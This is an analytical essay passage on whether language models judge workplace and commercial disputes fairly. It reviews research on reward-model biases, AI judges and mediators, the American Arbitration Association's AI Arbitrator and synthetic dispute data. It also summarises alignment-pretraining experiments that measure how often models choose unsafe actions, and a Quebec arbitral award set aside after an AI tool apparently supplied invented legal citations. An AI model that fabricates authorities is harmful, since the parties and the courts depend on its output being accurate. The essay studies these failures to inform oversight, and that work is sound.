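Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the objection more directly. A reward model is a program that scores answers during preference training, in place of human judges. Developers usually build one from an existing language model. The researchers had ten reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships,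 such as "love", and Llama-based models to words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference appeared even between models trained on the same human preferences, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama.

They then trained their own reward models with varying amounts of preference data. Roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma, but that number did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. Pretraining therefore leaves traces that preference training doesn't easily remove. But the experiment doesn't show which text caused those traces, and a preference for single words is very different from a judgment about a grievance. During preference training, a Llama-based model also came to score the word "compromises" more highly, which is some evidence against the compromise hypothesis.

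Showing that training text causes a difference in a model's behaviour requires changing the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models by adding artificial documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. On questions that offered a safe and an unsafe action, the model trained without these documents chose the unsafe action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. After both models had the same later training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%.

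That is strong evidence that pretraining text can affect a model's conduct after fine-tuning. But the added documents described the same behaviour that the questions tested, whereas a grievance letter describes what a human manager did. The effect can also reverse with later training. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly first raised the rate of unsafe choices from 45% to 51%, but the model trained on them ended up doing better than the ordinary one. We therefore can't safely infer a finished assistant's values from what its pretraining text lacked.

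Later training can also weaken some values without affecting others. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained models to have compassion for animals. Training them to be helpful then eroded that compassion, but training them to write code did not.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the problem of competing standards. One model was first trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences as a matter of affordability, and another on documents that explained them as support for America. Both were then fine-tuned on those same preferences. On other questions, each model's answers reflected the value in its own documents. The documents had determined which of two standards each model learned from identical examples. In the same way, text dominated by court judgments could conceivably determine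 which standard of fairness a model applies when told to be fair. However, the experiment's documents explained the intended values outright, which judgments seldom do.

Written principles don't remove the need for background knowledge either. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested models on situations where two legitimate principles conflict, and found many cases where models responded differently because the written rules gave no clear guidance. A workplace grievance can easily be such a case, since fairness to the worker may conflict with fairness to a supervisor who hasn't been heard. The objection is therefore convincing for values that developers spell out and test, but weaker for the many judgments that a word like "fair" leaves open.

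Researchers could check whether a bad answer comes from a lack of knowledge or from the wrong standard. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could have done the intended task, for example with a better prompt. Suppose a model responds to the warehouse worker's complaint by estimating her compensation. A researcher could ask again without adding facts, but tell it to look for a way both people could keep working there. If the new answer is good, the model already had the knowledge to repair the relationship and had applied a different standard by default. If the answer improves only after the researcher supplies real grievance outcomes, the model lacked knowledge.

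## How do models judge disputes when tested?

Researchers have tested language models as judges, mediators and HR advisers, mostly to find out how well they do the job. Such tests could also show that missing private decisions distort a model's values, if they met three conditions. The model's errors would have to match a distortion expected from the missing decisions. The missing decisions would have to explain those errors better than preference training or the wording of the prompt does. And the researchers would need real private decisions to compare with the model's. No known experiment meets all three conditions.

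### A war crimes appeal

The best-known test was first given to human judges. In 2016, Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military chief had supplied an allied army that committed war crimes, and the appeal depended on whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. Some judges received a precedent holding that it does not, which supported the conviction, and the others received one holding that it does. The researchers also varied the defendant. In one version he regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while in the other he mocked the tribunal. These details were meant to be irrelevant to the legal question.

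Legal scholars call judges formalists if they decide only by legal rules and precedents, and realists if morality, policy or personal preference also affects their decisions. The federal judges looked like realists, while the 91 law students in a follow-up published in 2024 looked like formalists. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o each of the case's four versions 25 times, after summarising the documents that were too long for the model. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups reported in the paper.

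| Defendant and precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic, precedent opposes conviction | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent opposes conviction | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Most of the contrast between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row, where the judges' figure is based on only about ten people. The small sample may also explain why judges upheld more convictions when the precedent supported reversal. GPT-4o was formalist only by comparison, since it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran called it "a formalist judge, not a human judge" in the first version of the paper, circulated in January 2025.

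One explanation they offer is that models absorb an "official story" from their training text, in which judges simply apply the law. The reasons the judges gave fit this account, since none of the judges mentioned sympathy even though it apparently affected their decisions. A published judgment can therefore leave out part of what decided the case. If arbitrators write the same way, releasing their confidential awards would not fill this gap.

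Prompting didn't make GPT-4o judge like the humans. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it acknowledged the defendant's later good works but dismissed them. When they asked it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons. It responded to sympathy only when they asked it to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the human judges. But they report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

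The researchers also ran the case 14 more times with other models or settings, and 12 of these runs gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout both received the full documents, but only Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy, so the summaries GPT-4o received may have hidden some of the cues.

GPT-4o's behaviour resembles the predicted distortion of putting legal fault first, but it was prompted to act as an appeals judge, whose job is to apply the law. To show that the model applies the wrong standard, researchers would need a dispute in which the legal answer differs from the one they want the model to give, such as a grievance about demeaning but lawful remarks.

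### A cap on damages

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated a second experiment, which Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the scenario, a passenger suffers severe injuries in a car accident, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. She can recover the full amount under Nebraska law, but only $250,000 under Kansas law as the scenario describes it. The accident happened in one state, and she and the driver both lived in the other. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

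Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. The others had to apply South Dakota's looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 gave the answer Posner and Saran considered correct in all 200 runs, whereas the judges gave it 52% of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%. They departed further from the law under the looser standard. Posner and Saran doubt that all of these departures were errors, because a court applying South Dakota's standard can consider more than where people live.

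Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while GPT-4o scored 90% and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the parties' home state every time, so it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. Two Llama 4 models avoided the cap much as the judges did. Posner and Saran think this may reflect criticism of such caps in the training text.

The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are weak evidence against the idea that models favour large remedies. Both accepted the smaller sum whenever the law required it, but neither had to propose a figure of its own. Other tests come closer to having models choose a remedy. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting what the European Court of Human Rights awards for non-financial harm. *DRAssist* (2025) has models decide each demand and name a winner in car-insurance and domain-name disputes. No known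 test compares the sums a model suggests with what parties to similar disputes privately accepted. Insurers' closed files, like those in the malpractice study, would make such a test possible.

### Mediation and blind rating

Mediation tests are more directly relevant to compromise and repairing relationships. In an early test, *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes themselves because real ones are private and hard to obtain. Members of the team and GPT-4o each chose up to three kinds of intervention from a Canadian government list of 13. Both then wrote a message to the parties, using the kinds the human had chosen. Other team members compared the results without knowing which were the model's.

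Evaluators compared GPT-4o's responses to 50 disputes with a human's. They rated its choice of intervention as equal or better in 62% of the disputes, and its messages as equal or better in 84%. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes nine ties. Evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19.

In one dispute, A asks B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human mediator wrote that B must delete the picture because keeping it without consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a picture that both would find funny instead, and the rater preferred GPT-4o's message. The mediator put legal fault first while the model tried to repair the relationship, which is the reverse of the predicted distortion. The model may also have been too soft on B, since A had asked for the picture to be deleted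 and perhaps had a right to that.

Blind rating reduces prejudice for or against machines, as long as the writing style doesn't reveal who wrote the message. It shows which message readers prefer, but not which one would have settled the dispute. In Tan and colleagues' study, the raters had no training in mediation. None of the writers or raters was a native English speaker, which may have given GPT-4o's fluent English an advantage.

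*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) later tested mediators in live disputes. In the experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, and GPT-4o played the angry buyer. Each pair had a GPT-5 mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The parties walked away without a deal in 47% of disputes with GPT-5, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. By another model's scoring, sellers' messages became less negative after GPT-5 intervened but did not change significantly after a human mediator did.

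GPT-5 also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that models neglect compromise, because the researchers told GPT-5 to guide the parties towards a voluntary agreement and showed it what each side cared about most. A better test would give a model both sides' accounts of a dispute without calling it a mediator, and record whether it recommends negotiation.

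In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a system built on language models prepared people for mediation about as well as human mediators did, based on participants' self-reported trust and confidence. It also predicted participants' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

Many newer tests use AI models in place of people. The *SoCRATES* (2026) benchmark uses scenarios that AI agents build from public disputes found on the web, so it relies on the same public substitute for confidential disputes as the training data. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), models play both sides of a cultural conflict and another model scores the mediation. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) also uses a model to judge how satisfied the simulated parties are. If missing records had distorted how every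 model evaluates outcomes, the scoring model would probably share the distortion and fail to detect it.

### HR decisions and the identity of the parties

No known test has models rule on workplace grievances and compares their rulings with those of HR departments. The closest work concerns hiring. *HireWatch* (2026) gave HR professionals and 18 models the same hiring task and measured how often their choices conflicted with employment law. For professionals who saw only a job description, the rate was 1.2%. It was 11.6% for a separate group who also saw a company policy memo at odds with the law, and 1.9% when the memo came with a strong instruction to obey the law.

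If a memo can affect professionals this much, a model's advice in an HR system may depend more on the employer's instructions than on its training data. An archive of HR decisions would also include decisions people made under similar pressure, so training on it could teach a model to give in to that pressure too.

Models also treat people differently according to who they are. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), models predicted sentences in Chinese criminal cases while the researchers changed details about the people involved. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave penniless defendants about 2.3 months less than defendants with a million in savings, and women about 1.3 months less than men. Llama 3.1 8B gave sentences about two months shorter when the judge was a woman. The researchers tested so many characteristics that some differences would appear by chance.

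Civil disputes show similar effects. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) measured whether a model's legal information favoured the user over the opposing party. Llama 3 gave favourable information more often to women and non-binary users than to men. Qwen3 gave it more often to Black users than to White users, and less often to users of mixed ethnicity. In hiring, by contrast, models that screened résumés favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases, according to a study by Wilson and Caliskan cited in *BiasLab* (2026).

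The missing-decisions hypothesis doesn't predict these particular patterns, and prejudice in public text or in later training could explain them equally well. Private decisions may have biases of their own. *Power Echoes* (2026) warns that people who moderate online conflicts between unequal parties can be swayed by the stronger side's confident language and habit of citing rules. A manager who hears a warehouse worker's complaint against her supervisor could easily make the same mistake.

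### A test against real private decisions

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) compared a model's predictions with decisions that outsiders can't normally read. It used appeals by sellers whom a large e-commerce platform had restricted (two of the three researchers work at Amazon). A first reviewer had rejected each appeal, and a second had then confirmed or overturned the rejection. Claude Sonnet 4 had to predict the second reviewer's decision.

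| What Claude Sonnet 4 could use | Agreement with second reviewer |
|---|---|
| The case file | 70.8% |
| The case file, with the option to ask for more information | 87.5% |
| The case file and similar past cases | 63.0% |
| The case file and similar past cases, with the option to ask | 66.7% |
| Past cases broken down into evidence, checks and reasons, with the option to ask | 95.8% |

Letting the model ask for more information helped more than giving it the archive. Du and colleagues suggest that many errors came from checks the file didn't record, such as confirming an invoice with a supplier. In those cases the model lacked facts, and there is no sign that it had the wrong standard. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counted a request for information as correct if the second reviewer had relied on evidence missing from the file.

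The test was small, with percentages that fit about 24 cases in some rows and 27 in others, so the apparent harm from adding past cases could be the difference between 17 right out of 24 and 17 right out of 27. The best system used both the archive and a new way of organising it, and the study can't fully separate their effects. That system also performed well in live use, agreeing with the second reviewer in 132 of 136 cases.

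The researchers gave the model the past cases when it made each decision but never trained it on them, so the study provides no evidence of how training on an archive would affect a model's values. A decision that matches the second reviewer's is also not necessarily fair, because the platform was judging appeals against restrictions it had imposed itself. A larger benchmark in the same field, *CyberJurors* (2026), has 6,000 real disputes between buyers and sellers, but its creators collected them all from public sources.

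### The missing experiment

No known study has compared matched models trained with and without private dispute records, partly because such experiments require so much computation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) calls controlled changes to the pretraining data of large language models computationally prohibitive and uses a small artificial substitute instead.

A version that needs less computing looks feasible, though. Tice and colleagues also added their documents about well-behaved AI systems only in the last 1% of pretraining. After later training, these models were within about two percentage points of models trained with such documents throughout. Researchers could therefore copy one nearly finished model instead of training each one from the start. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a similar method, in which researchers edit a batch of training data,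 retrain the model on it and measure how its behaviour changes.

One copy of the model would finish its training on an archive of grievance files, arbitration awards and settlements. Another would finish on the same amount of public text about disputes, to control for the effect of simply reading more about disputes. Both would then go through identical fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers should repeat the whole process several times, because training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

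They would then test both models on 400 private disputes kept out of the archive, preferably from employers that contributed nothing to it. Each test file should contain both sides' accounts and the evidence as it stood before the decision, to avoid the hindsight found in judgments. They would measure how often each model's recommendation matches the private decision. Experienced mediators and employment specialists would also rate the fairness of each recommendation without knowing which model wrote it or how the dispute ended.

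The two measures could disagree if the model trained on the archive matched HR decisions more often but the experts found it no fairer. It would then have learned employers' habits but not fairer judgment. The most informative cases would be those like the warehouse worker's, where conduct breaks workplace rules but not the law. The hypothesis would gain support if the model trained on public text tended to dismiss such complaints, while the model trained on the archive recommended practical changes that the experts considered fairer.

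For 400 cases, the margin on a rate near 50% is again about 5 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400)). Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one model is right in a fifth of the cases, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.4 points, compared with about 7 for separate sets. An improvement of two or three points could still go unnoticed. Cases from the same employer tend to resemble each other, so 400 cases from four companies would give a much less precise estimate than 400 from a hundred.

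## What happens when an institution trains on its own private records?

The American Arbitration Association already has the kind of archive such an experiment would need, and it has built a product from part of it. In November 2025 it launched the "AI Arbitrator", a system that drafts awards in small construction disputes for a human arbitrator to edit and sign. According to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, the association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards. The association wanted to save time and money, not to learn how private records affect a model's values.

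### From submissions to a signed award

At its launch, the system took only two-party disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without witnesses. For example, a contractor might claim unpaid fees, and the building's owner might reply that the work was defective. Both parties must agree to use the system; otherwise, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. Each side submits a position statement, evidence and legal sources. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the steps after that.

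| What the AI writes | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of the claims, exhibits and legal sources | The parties |
| A summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| Summaries of the key issues for decision | The arbitrator |
| An analysis of each issue | The arbitrator |
| A proposed award | The arbitrator, who edits and issues it |

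The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, only the award that the arbitrator issues.

"Trained" could mean that the awards changed the model's weights, or that they mainly helped people write and test its instructions. The journalist Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that the system runs on OpenAI's models and refers to handbooks in which arbitrators explain how they evaluate parts of a case. Two lawyers, Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, wrote in Law360 (2025) that the association refined the system with examples labelled by experts and that it uses structured prompts. They put the number of training cases at about 1,400. These accounts don't settle how the awards were used. If the awards only shaped the instructions, much of how the system judges fairness would still come from OpenAI's training.

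The American Arbitration Association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same time figure three weeks before the launch, based on "early testing". According to a leaflet (American Arbitration Association, 2025), the savings are based on documents-only construction cases, but the product page now advertises them for commercial cases too. The association also projects that cases that usually take 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45, a cut of 40–50%, which is about twice the advertised time saving. The product page gives neither the number of cases completed nor an error rate.

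The closest thing to a measure of accuracy is the association's claim, which Feiner reports, that human arbitrators disagree with the AI about as often as they disagree with each other. Even if this is true, the AI could be less fair than a human arbitrator. Suppose two arbitrators reading the same file disagree in 20% of cases, sometimes because one favors contractors and sometimes because one favors owners. The AI could also disagree with arbitrators in 20% of cases, but favor the owner in every disagreement.

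It is also unclear whether the earlier parties consented. The association's FAQ says that training on real awards gives the system expertise "while protecting confidentiality", but it doesn't mention consent. Removing names can prevent exposure, but it doesn't give the parties a choice about whether their dispute is used to help decide other people's.

### What the archive leaves out

A private archive has selection effects of its own. A construction dispute entered this archive only if someone filed it with the association, the parties failed to settle, and an arbitrator decided it without a hearing. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) points out that the documents-only rule excludes cases that depend on testimony or credibility. The awards probably contain the same hindsight as tribunal judgments. The association also receives the parties' original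 submissions, but it describes its training material as awards.

This selection was mostly an advantage for the system's first task, because the training cases resembled the new ones. According to the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the association chose construction partly because it handles thousands of such cases a year, many with standardised documents. But a lawyer writing in Best Lawyers asks which cases the awards came from and who won them. Neither the product page nor the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) gives a breakdown.

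The training records match the cases less closely as the system expands. By December 2026 the association had opened it to commercial cases, which can concern anything from a software licence to a late delivery. The product page doesn't list any commercial awards used to prepare the system for these cases. Bates and Torres-Fowler had warned that it would be hard to find other groups of cases as uniform as the construction ones. Even 1,500 awards would contain few examples of unusual problems. An issue that arises in one case in fifty would appear in only about 30 of them.

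The association produces roughly 400 reasoned employment decisions a year, so it would take about four years to match the number of awards it used for construction. But the warehouse worker's complaint depends on what her supervisor said and why he cut her shifts, and the documents may not establish either. An employment archive limited to documents-only cases would leave out most disputes like hers, while one that included hearings would often lack a record of the testimony. Neither archive would cover cases that settle.

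Consumer disputes look technically easier because an argument over a phone bill, much like a small construction claim, may need only the contract, the bill and a few emails. But the same company may appear in hundreds of these cases, under a contract it wrote. A summary of Above the Law's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* reports that the association has considered insurance cases, especially frequent, low-value disputes between insurers and medical providers. Both sides in those disputes may arbitrate often, which would make them more like construction disputes than employment disputes.

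Consent also means less when one side has little choice. A builder and an owner can each turn the AI down without losing anything important, but many workers have to accept arbitration to get a job. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) suggests that if Congress ever allows arbitration by AI alone, a standard-form clause should not count as consent, and that Congress might reserve employment discrimination claims for human arbitrators. His proposals don't cover the association's current system, which he considers lawful because a person makes the final decision.

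### Why past awards are not a neutral standard

Arbitrators often have to apply a contract's terms even when they are unfair. In one Quebec dispute, a care home operator claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for a period when it had beds available but wasn't paid. The agreement required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but the operator sent it almost three years after the health body's final refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator, who had no authority under the agreement to change its terms, rejected the claim as too late. A model trained on awards like this could learn to enforce deadlines, but it would not learn whether the operator deserved the money.

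These facts come from the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), which set the award aside for a different reason. The judgment also records an argument that another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion in a dispute raising the same issue. An archive can therefore contain conflicting answers to the same question. A model trained on it would tend to adopt the more common answer, which might be more common only because the arbitrators who favour it get more work.

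Employment arbitration provides the best evidence of a tilt in the awards themselves. Alexander Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) examined 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007, using data that a California law requires it to publish. Arbitrators decided 1,213 of them by award, and employees won 21.4% of those. The median award to a winning employee was $36,500 and the mean was about $110,000. Employees won less often and received less when the employer was a repeat player, and they also did worse when the same arbitrator had heard more than one case involving that employer. Colvin and Mark Gough found both patterns again in 2015, in 2,802 awards from 2003 to 2013, although that period includes the years covered by the first study.

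Arbitrators who hope for more work have a reason to please an employer that may hire them again. But large employers may also have better lawyers and better records, or they may settle strong claims early and let only the weak ones reach an arbitrator. In the earlier example of a hundred workers whose employers knew which claims were strong, workers won only 20% of trials even though the court had no bias at all. (The example's figures are invented, so its closeness to Colvin's 21.4% is a coincidence.)

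Early settlement does not explain as well why employers do better with arbitrators they have already faced. An employer that settles the strong claims against it should do about equally well with every arbitrator. But arbitrators are not necessarily favoring these employers to win more business, since employers may return to arbitrators whose existing views suit them.

A developer would need to know which explanation is right. If arbitrators favour repeat customers, some of the awards are wrong, and experts could in principle find and remove them. If employers settle the strong claims, every award could be correct and the collection would still be misleading. A model could learn from it that large employers are usually in the right, and apply this to a worker with a strong claim who had refused a low offer. Deleting employers' names would not fully solve this, because a mention of an HR department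 or a 40-page staff handbook also indicates a large employer.

None of this shows that the AI Arbitrator favours anyone. Construction companies often arbitrate against other businesses, and no known study has tested the system for a repeat-player effect. However, if the association retrained the system on awards it had helped draft, the retraining could strengthen any early bias.

### The side with more files

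An arbitration provider at least receives cases from both sides. An insurer, an online platform or a large employer has only its own files, but it may have thousands, including the settlements that an archive of awards lacks, while its opponent usually has only one file. In the Quebec case, one side maintained even the register of past awards, because the agreement gives that task to a committee that bargains for public employers in the health sector.

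Suppose the warehouse worker's employer has settled 1,000 similar complaints and knows that 95% of workers accept £6,000. It can offer her £6,000 even if her claim is worth £12,000, and she can't easily tell that the offer is low. A model trained on the settlement records to predict what workers accept would learn how badly they needed the money as well as how strong their claims were. It could predict acceptance very accurately and still recommend unfair settlements.

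In the 1990s, long before language models, several large American car insurers adopted Colossus, a program that converts details of an injury into a recommended settlement range. Each insurer tunes the program to its own past payments. In 2010 one of them, Allstate, agreed to pay $10 million to end an investigation by state regulators into how it used Colossus. If an insurer has been paying too little, tuning the program to its past payments makes the low figure look normal.

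Platforms may have even larger archives. Above the Law notes that eBay has used a bot for some time to resolve disputes between buyers and sellers. Some platform decisions, like the seller appeals that Du and colleagues studied, concern restrictions the platform itself imposed. Pooling several companies' files might dilute one company's habits, but not those the whole industry shares.

The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator could narrow the gap a little. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it applies the AI Arbitrator's method to one party's submission and produces a non-binding result. A small builder could use it to get a rough idea of a claim's prospects before spending money on arbitration, but the estimate would rest on one side's story. A company with hundreds of cases could compare the simulator's results with how its own disputes ended and learn when to trust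 it, which a first-time user can't do.

### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

The association relies mainly on the human arbitrator to correct the AI. The Quebec award shows that this kind of check can fail badly, although that case didn't involve the association or its system.

The only authorities supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning were one article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and the arbitration award did not exist. A ruling with a similar reference number did exist, but it concerned a 30-day limit set by labour legislation, not by a contract as the arbitrator had claimed. The judge, Martin Sheehan, inferred without expert evidence that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to an AI tool and had given up reviewing the result. He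 set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

Sheehan faulted the award because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide and were entitled to his judgment. He did not find that the care home operator should have won. A Quebec court can't overturn an award merely because the arbitrator misread the law, and Sheehan rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy. An appeal court had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. Sheehan also wrote that minor use of AI as a drafting tool, or a mistaken citation on a less important issue, might not justify the same outcome.

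The operator's side could expose the problem because anyone can look up a court decision and find that it doesn't exist. A skewed standard of fairness is much harder to expose, because a draft that consistently undervalued subcontractors' claims could still cite real clauses, invoices and law. Sheehan listed bias from training data among the risks of AI in court, along with developers' secrecy about how their systems work, but the invented cases were enough to decide this case. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when there are no such obvious errors.

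The association's system has better protections than a lone arbitrator with a chatbot. Both sides can correct the AI's summaries before anyone decides, which isn't possible with a forum post or a published judgment. Their corrections should catch a missing invoice or a misread date, but they can't catch a bad standard, because the parties don't see the analysis in which the AI applies it.

Evans proposes several signs that an arbitrator reviewing the AI's work is exercising real judgment, including access to the evidence, enough expertise to assess the AI's reasoning and the power to reject it. He considers the review cosmetic if the arbitrator lacks time or the institution discourages changes. He concludes that the review in the association's system is real, but he bases this on the association's own description of the process. Nobody appears to have measured what its arbitrators do in practice.

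The time saved could also weaken the human review. Feiner writes that an arbitrator in an ordinary case might start with hundreds of pages of documents, whereas the system supplies organised summaries. An arbitrator who reads all the documents anyway loses much of the time saved, and one who reads only the summaries relies on the AI to choose what matters. The reviewers are also arbitrators trained by the association, and they may share the habits of those who wrote the 1,500 awards. They would not correct a bias that they regard as normal.

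The association could test its reviewers without publishing anyone's dispute. It could give the same closed cases to two groups of arbitrators, only one of which sees the AI's draft, and compare their awards. It could also plant errors in some drafts, such as a misapplied clause or a sum 30% too low, and count how many the reviewers correct. Reporting only how often arbitrators change a draft would be less informative, because a low rate could mean either good drafts or careless review. A low rate of changes in real cases would be reassuring if reviewers had caught 90 of 100 planted errors, but worrying if they had caught 40.

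## Can synthetic disputes fill the gap?

A developer with no access to anybody's files can still train on disputes, by having a model or a simulation write them. Such synthetic data can describe the ordinary grievance that never reaches a court, and it exposes no one if the people in it are invented. But somebody or something has to decide how each invented dispute ends. The three main methods differ mostly in where that information comes from. (Text that a model generates from a private archive is a separate matter, since real records stand behind it.)

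### A model writes from a rulebook

The simplest method is to give a model a statute, a company policy or a list of values and ask for disputes that test it. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards an organisation's values, uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write workplace dilemmas. The prompt contains one value, its definition and an instruction to write three to five sentences about someone who must uphold or violate that value. Each scenario ends with an open question, so the answer must come from another source.

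*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a method that produces the answers too, using part of the procedure from Li and colleagues' cheese experiment. A newer Qwen model lists 100 areas of conversation where a value might matter and writes realistic questions for each. It then answers the questions under instructions that include a description of the value. After filtering, this gives 5,000 training examples for each of 66 values.

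Synthetic disputes add only the information in the rules used to generate them. If an employer's policy forbids a supervisor accused of retaliation to set the complainant's shifts, a model can generate hundreds of cases from that rule, and training on them may well teach it. But the policy doesn't show how often managers follow it, or what workers accept when managers break it. The same limit applies to *LegalOne* (2026), a family of legal models. Because legal documents often leave out steps, its developers had a larger model turn textbooks, commentaries and academic papers into step-by-step reasoning. That can make the law easier to learn, but it adds no evidence about private disputes.

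Models also tend to write typical cases. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they over-represent the most common patterns in their training text, so the data they write loses unusual perspectives and can exaggerate the models' social biases. To counter this, the prompt in *VIAS* asks for a new role, setting and stakes each time. But it also bars the dilemma from depending on any other organisational value. This keeps the experiment clean but makes the grievances less realistic, since a real one can set two values against each other.

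### Models play the parties

In the second method, models argue the dispute and may or may not settle. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* starts from 330 real disputes in a database from China's Supreme People's Court. The database omits the mediations to protect privacy, so the researchers had models play the parties and the mediator, and produced more than 14,000 simulated mediations.

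With no special instructions, all the parties accepted the mediator's proposal in 82% of cases. That rate fell to 11% when the researchers told every party to compete and rose to 99% when they told every party to compromise. A developer could therefore get almost any settlement rate by rewriting the instructions, and the court's database can't show which rate is right.

To check realism, legal experts reconstructed the mediation in 20 of the disputes, and experts then compared the reconstructions with simulated versions on 18 points. Most comparisons were ties. On awareness of fairness, experts rated the human version better five times and the simulated one twice. But the database omits the mediation, so the reconstructions were informed guesses. The researchers also cite the simulation's fit with sociological theories, such as the theory that a group becomes more extreme when everyone in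 it behaves alike, but a model trained on text about those theories could produce the same fit.

Conversations between real people are a harder test. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 conversations between people with 250 simulated ones for each of four models, using the same kind of quarrel over a basketball jersey as Hale and Gratch.

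| Who played both sides | Ended with someone walking away | Average gap between the two sides' scores |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 14 |

Half of these disputes would end in failure in training data generated by Gemini, and none would in data generated by Claude. The human participants were also role-playing, so their 13% failure rate isn't a real-world rate either.

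The choice of model also affects which side does better. In a related paper, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), Kwon and colleagues estimated the effect of being the buyer or the seller, controlling for personality. Their estimates imply that sellers scored about 34 points more than buyers when GPT-4o mini played both sides, while buyers scored about 24 points more when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Among people, buyers scored about 6 points more. If the roles were worker and employer, a training set of simulated disputes could favour one of them without anyone intending it.

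Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction*, trained a small model on simulated conversations. GPT-4o extracted the claims, facts and evidence from 4,532 Chinese civil judgments. One model played the client, another played a lawyer who had to draft the document that starts a lawsuit, and a third corrected them when they strayed from their roles. Training on these conversations and some legal question-and-answer data raised the small model's average drafting score from 58 to 74 out of 100, ahead of GPT-4o's 71.

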